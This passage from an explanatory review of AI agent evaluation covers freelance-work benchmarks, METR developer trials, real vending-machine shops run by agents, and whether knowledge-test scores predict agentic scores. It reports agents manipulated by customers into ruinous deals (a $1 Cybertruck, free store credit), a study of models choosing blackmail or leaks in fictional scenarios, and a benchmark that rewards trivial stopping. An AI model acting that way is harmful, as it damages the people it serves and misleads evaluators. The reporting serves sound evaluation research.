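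| Average time for a person | 28.9 hours | About 7 hours |
| Judges | Trained evaluators and subject experts, who know which version is the professional's | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which version is the human's |
| Pass rule | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | As good as or better than the professional's work |
| GPT-5.2's result | 2.5% | 70.9% |

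A GDPval task specifies a deliverable and supplies the material for it. In a whole project, an agent may have to produce several things that fit together, and one bad part can make the rest unusable. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the agent has a 70.9% chance of doing each one acceptably. If the parts are independent, all ten will be acceptable only about 3% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.2's result on freelance projects.

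The match is partly a coincidence, though. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success doesn't fall as human completion time rises, as it should if the number of parts were the main difficulty. The Center for AI Safety points out that transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but still beyond agents, while agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Similarly, METR notes that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job doesn't predict whether a model can do it. The kind of work therefore probably explains more of the gap than its length. GPT-5.2, for example, was much better at writing documents than at operating design software and checking what the result looked like.

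AI seems to be improving broadly at written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI performance on more than 6,000 job tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings. They found gradual improvement across many tasks at once rather than sudden jumps in a few. However, they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study can't show how well AI handles the rest of those jobs.

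Even Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* omits a good deal of a freelancer's work. It excludes direct contact with clients, so an agent never has to find out what a client really wants or respond to complaints about a first draft. It also excludes back-end programming, though agents may do that better than most of the included work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI conclude that progress on such benchmarks should go along with real usefulness, but that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are too self-contained.

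### Experienced developers with AI tools

Field studies can include the parts of a job that benchmarks leave out. In a trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI tools. The developers took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed. Before starting, they expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

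This surprised METR, because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Let $t$ be the time a developer needs to do a job alone, $o$ the time spent instructing the agent, waiting and reviewing its work, and $p$ the chance that the work is usable. If the developer has to start again after a failure, using the agent takes $o+(1-p)t$ on average, so it saves time only when

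$$p>\frac{o}{t}$$

If instructions and review take 20 minutes, giving an agent a one-hour job saves time on average only if its success rate is above 33%. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution to one of the internal issues. With a review of that length, a five-minute job requires a success rate above 70%, even if the instructions take no time.

Under this formula, experienced maintainers gain less from an agent for two reasons. They know the code, so $t$ is short, and their standards are high, so they are less likely to be able to use the agent's work than a test score suggests. A newcomer to the same code could save time with the same agent. The formula is too pessimistic when a developer can repair a failed attempt or do something else while waiting.

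METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR considers both unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others didn't submit tasks they would hate to do without it. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so the true benefit is probably larger than estimated. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

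The returning developers' results may have changed because of better models, practice or the tasks they held back, and the follow-up can't separate these causes. It still makes the original slowdown a poor guide to what developers would experience with the tools of late 2026.

### Shops with real customers

The physical vending machines also test how agents deal with people who want something, a skill that simulations test poorly. Customers in the original Vending-Bench buy according to a formula and can't talk an agent into a discount. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. Agents chose the products, suppliers and prices, and chatted with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people stocked the machines.

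Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The agents used their tools effectively and did small tasks well, but they planned badly and tended to put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. He ended up with about $49,000 of credit without paying anything. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It cancelled orders only after a question about the shop's finances prompted it to ask Andon Labs for advice. Any model that can pass a graduate-level exam can do this arithmetic, so the agent's mistakes probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

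Many of these customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed tricking the agents, and Andon Labs says that most machines faced several attempts a day. An ordinary office would probably have produced fewer serious failures. But the staff also rescued the agents from some of their mistakes, which made the results look better.

Anthropic had a similar experience in its San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with Andon Labs' help. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks worth about $15. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had largely stopped losing money. By then, Anthropic had given the agent newer models and better tools, and required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. This suggests that some failures in the field come from how people set up the job,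 and that an ordinary business procedure can prevent them.

### Research that the authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on work without a fixed answer. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

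Programs can check whether an experiment runs, but someone has to decide whether it answers an interesting question and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The authors had worked on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge this, but they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The study is still useful because it used models from 2026, so its results are less likely to be out of date than those of the early shops and the first developer trial.

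### How much to discount a score

Anyone using a benchmark to decide whether to hand over a job has to allow for scores that are too high or too low. For code that nobody will review, the score is probably too high, because METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Flawed tests that fail correct code offset some of this, but they offset little if a maintainer would reject that code anyway.

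The field studies from 2025 probably understate what agents can do now, because their users were often new to the tools and the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under eight months. Small samples also make a result less certain, and the error could be in either direction. It would be a mistake to apply METR's discount of one half to a 2026 model, which may write tidier code than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, or to a private script that has to work only once.

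For a better comparison, METR suggests that future studies let both people and agents revise their patches after review, and measure how long each takes to produce a finished one. Agents would then get credit for responding to criticism. If the study also counted reviewers' time, it would show whether a patch an agent wrote in ten minutes took maintainers an hour to review.

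## Do knowledge scores predict agentic scores?

Agentic benchmarks cost far more to run than question sets. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $595 for all 500, while a GPQA question costs less than a cent. Evaluators could skip most of the expensive tests if question-set scores predicted how well a model works as an agent. These scores predict it fairly well when the models differ greatly in strength, but less well when the models are similar. Even a good prediction doesn't mean that the two kinds of test measure the same ability.

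### One hidden ability

If a single hidden ability determined every score, all tests would put the models in the same order. Real scores also depend on luck and on skills that only some tests need, so researchers ask how much of the variation a common ability could account for. Factor analysis does this with a simple model:

$$z_{ij}=\lambda_j\,g_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The model's hidden ability is $g_i$, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the test and the hidden ability, and its square is the share of the test's variation that the ability accounts for. If this statistical model is right, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

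In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied the method to Artificial Analysis scores for 156 language models on ten tests. A comparison with random data supported a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores.

| Test | Content | Loading | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science | 0.943 | 89% |
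| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | **agentic:** command-line jobs | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ²-bench | **agentic:** customer service | 0.818 | 67% |
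| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 0.768 | 59% |

Only two of the ten tests are agentic, and both fit the common factor better than Humanity's Last Exam does. The loadings imply a correlation of 0.79 between GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ means that two tests put a random pair of models in the same order with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

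At a correlation of 0.79, two tests rank 79% of model pairs in the same order. For Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, the implied correlation is 0.64, and the two tests rank about 28% of pairs in opposite orders. So it is unsurprising that GPT-6 Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam and leads it on Terminal-Bench.

This analysis could easily miss a separate agentic ability, because it includes only two agentic tests, and two are usually too few to define a second factor reliably. Such an ability would make the two tests correlate more strongly than the 0.68 their loadings imply.

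In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the link between knowledge and agentic work more directly. They combined scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared the result with success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Across 20 models, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.60. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.8. Each model also attempted each task only once, and chance differences in the results would tend to make the correlation look weaker than it is.

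### Choosing questions that predict

Averaging over a whole question set may waste information, because some questions could predict agentic success much better than others. Song and colleagues searched for these better predictors among more than 44,000 items from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, which covered subjects such as science, planning, short programs and reading web pages. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they chose 100 items and used them to predict a model's score.

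Song and colleagues chose items in two ways. They searched for some by looking for the strongest rank correlation between item results and agentic scores, across the models whose agentic scores were known. The rest also had to contribute a lot to the main patterns in the whole pool of results. A regression (a formula fitted to known cases) then predicted a new model's agentic score from its results on the chosen items. They fitted the regression to many random redraws of the agentic tasks, so that it would depend less on which tasks the benchmark happened to contain. Without this step, the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 percentage points.

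With so many items and only 14 models, some items will match the agentic scores by luck. Suppose that on each item, a random six of 13 models answer correctly. The chance that those six are the six best agents is one in 1,716, so about 26 items in a pool of 44,000 would appear to separate strong agents from weak ones perfectly.

Song and colleagues therefore tested each prediction on a model that had not been used to choose the items or fit the formula. They left out each model in turn, repeated the whole procedure with the other 13, and predicted the missing score. The average error of Lasso, a rival method that chooses items and fits the formula in one step, rose from 0.5 points on models used to fit it to 5.7 points on new ones.

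| Agentic benchmark | Task | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | research with tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing code | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | repairing code, with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

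The prediction error is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the lowest rank correlation. When models' scores are close together, any guess near the average will be close to the true scores. One version of Lasso missed by only 7.5 points on average over the four benchmarks, even though its predictions had no rank correlation with the true scores. PACE halves that error, which is useful but less impressive than "within four points" sounds.

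The result is still good evidence that inexpensive questions can help predict agentic performance. The 14 models, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, came out within about a year of each other, so the result doesn't depend on comparing new models with very old ones. However, three of the four benchmarks concern software, and every model used the same harness, so the method may not work as well for a year-long business simulation or for a model with a better harness than the others.

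It would be useful to compare PACE with a prediction based on each model's plain average over all 19 question sets. If that prediction were almost as accurate, general strength would explain most of PACE's success. The results offer weak evidence for this, since rankings based on 25 items were about as accurate as those based on 100.

### Evidence for separate abilities

Some comparisons find almost no link. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) studied base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It compared their scores on general tests with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the finished versions. Scores for knowledge (MMLU), programming (EvalPlus) and school mathematics (GSM8K) all correlated weakly with SWE-bench Verified scores. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their SWE-bench Verified scores spanned 30 points.

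Part of that range may come from the later training, since a company can put much more effort into coding agents than its competitors do. The base model is scored before this training, so its score can't reflect the effects.

As a replacement, Qin and colleagues propose another question set, with nearly 6,000 questions made from records of successful agent runs. In some, the model reads the first steps of a run and chooses the best plan for the next step. In others, it writes the next command or picks the correct way to install a program, where the wrong options leave out steps or put them in the wrong order. They report that these questions predict agentic performance better than general tests do. MMLU may therefore be a weak predictor more because of what it asks about than because of its format.

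Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the common factor has weakened over time. He used principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs, this combination accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the newer reasoning models had become more specialised.

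The last figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor statistically. Having so few models also pushes the figure up, because four models can differ from their average in only three independent ways, so one component always captures a large share of the variance. Random scores for four models on four tests would give about 60% on average, almost as much as the 64% he found. The 92% came from eight models and is much harder to attribute to chance, so the evidence that a general factor rose is better than the evidence that it fell.

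None of the four tests is agentic either. In a related analysis that added GPQA Diamond, the second component separated GSM8K and short programs from GPQA and harder mathematics, and it accounted for only 7% of the variation. That division is between kinds of question, so we can't tell from it whether acting over many steps is a separate ability.

Knowledge scores can be a worse guide to a model's conduct than to its skill. Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to avoid such behaviour less (a rank correlation of −0.44), although general strength helped these models complete customer-service tasks.

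### How both results can be true

Knowledge and agentic scores can correlate strongly across all models but weakly among models of similar strength. One reason is that newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose companies release three generations of models, whose average scores on both a knowledge test and an agentic test are 20%, then 50%, then 80%. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two scores are unrelated. Across all three generations, the correlation is still 0.86. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age.

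Krakauer acknowledges that this trend inflates correlations between benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a similar argument about size. Models with more parameters score higher on most tests, so a factor that looks like general ability may mostly reflect size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect the scores, and which accounts for measurement error. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method based on scaling laws did.

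Even if one ability really does drive both scores, the correlation falls when evaluators look only at similar models. Let $r$ be the correlation over all models and $u$ the spread of knowledge scores in the smaller group, as a fraction of the spread over all models. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in the smaller group is

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

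Statisticians call this range restriction. With $r=0.9$ and $u=0.3$, the shared part of the variance shrinks from 0.81 to 0.073 while the unshared part stays at 0.19, so the correlation falls to about 0.53.

| Spread of knowledge scores, compared with all models | If the overall correlation is 0.90 | If the overall correlation is 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.36 |
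| 10% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The 30-point range among models with nearly equal MMLU scores is therefore less surprising than it looks. Suppose MMLU and SWE-bench Verified scores have an overall correlation of 0.79, and SWE-bench Verified scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Among models with identical MMLU scores, SWE-bench Verified scores would still have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Six such models would span about 31 points on average.

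Comparing models of the same generation can help distinguish a shared ability from a shared trend. In the three-generation example, which has only a shared trend, the correlation within a generation is zero. With a shared ability and an overall correlation of 0.86, it would be about 0.45 in a generation with 30% of the overall spread in scores. PACE's rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.89 among recent models are hard to reconcile with a correlation of zero. But Song and colleagues selected their items for predictive power, so a standard knowledge score might predict agentic scores much less well for the same 14 models.

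### Full marks, small samples and targeted training

When the leading models approach full marks on a question set, as they have on GPQA Diamond, its scores can't predict which of them is the better agent. Researchers must keep replacing saturated tests, creating what Krakauer calls a "moving battery", so they can't directly compare the factors from different years. His fitted curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92%, which newer models have already passed.

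Correlations from a handful of models can also be very misleading. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge, which asks a model to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which would suggest that models better at one tend to be worse at the other, but it was +0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

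The eighteen models also amount to fewer than eighteen independent cases, because models from the same company share training data and methods. When Wang and colleagues left out one company at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

Training for a benchmark can raise or lower its correlation with other benchmarks. If every company trains for both GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, scores on the two rise together even if the underlying skills are unrelated. If only one company trains heavily for SWE-bench Verified, its model improves on that benchmark but not on GPQA, and the skills look less related than they are.

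### Predicting a score and measuring an ability

PACE's items for SWE-bench Verified show why a good predictor can be a poor measure. The benchmark asks agents to repair code from a written description, yet 34 of the 100 chosen items come from a test about images of web pages and another 29 are visual puzzles. Only seven come from tests that involve writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already handle the coding questions, so those questions don't separate the models, but the visual ones do.

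That is a sensible way to predict a ranking, but it doesn't show that repairing code consists largely of solving visual puzzles. Song and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the chosen items as evidence of what each agentic benchmark requires. Their method picks items that separate these 14 models, so it will rarely pick items that test a skill all the models have, even if the benchmark requires that skill. They also warn that the weights on individual items may be unreliable.

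The difference matters most once companies know which items evaluators use. A company could train its model on visual puzzles and raise the model's predicted coding score without improving its coding. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the items regularly or keeping them secret. They also expect larger errors for models that work very differently from the original 14, so someone still has to run the expensive tests from time to time.

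In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Two signs of this are that its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, a test of error recovery should rank models more like another recovery test does than like GPQA does.

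Haznitrama and colleagues' own tests illustrate how hard it is to demonstrate both. The researchers adapted three tests from human psychology, including one in which a model has to work out a card-sorting rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so it mostly tracked general strength. One component, in which models complete a pattern in a grid of images, looked more distinctive. It had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns.

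That combination is desirable, but the second figure comes from six models and depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored far above the others on both tests. Without it, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.65, and five models are too few to show that the link is real.

### What a new agentic benchmark has to show

A new agentic benchmark adds information if it improves predictions of something people care about, beyond what cheap tests already provide. For example, the outcome could be the share of an agent's patches that maintainers accept. With $K$ for a model's knowledge score and $A$ for its score on the new benchmark, evaluators could fit

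$$\text{outcome}=a+b\,K+c\,A+\text{error}$$

and check whether including $A$ gives better predictions for models that they left out of the fit. A high correlation between $A$ and the outcome isn't enough, because both may simply rise with general strength.

Wang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on three safety benchmarks, using success on τ²-bench as the outcome. After they controlled for knowledge, none of the three had a detectable correlation with task success. With at most 19 models, however, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take roughly 85 models. Few agentic benchmarks have results for that many, and running 85 models at SWE-bench Verified's price would cost around $50,000.

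Evaluators also need to know what a trivial strategy would score. On R-Judge's main metric, a model that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five models that can partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Agentic benchmarks can have the same flaw. For example, ToolMaze gives credit to an agent that stops at every permanent error.

A cheaper way to isolate an ability is to change only one feature of a task. An evaluator can run the same job with and without a tool fault, or with full and incomplete instructions, as several of the tests of recovery and ambiguity do. General strength helps in both versions, so the difference between the two scores is a better measure of the ability than either score alone. The difference is noisier, though. If each success rate has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about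 7 points, and halving it takes four times as many runs.
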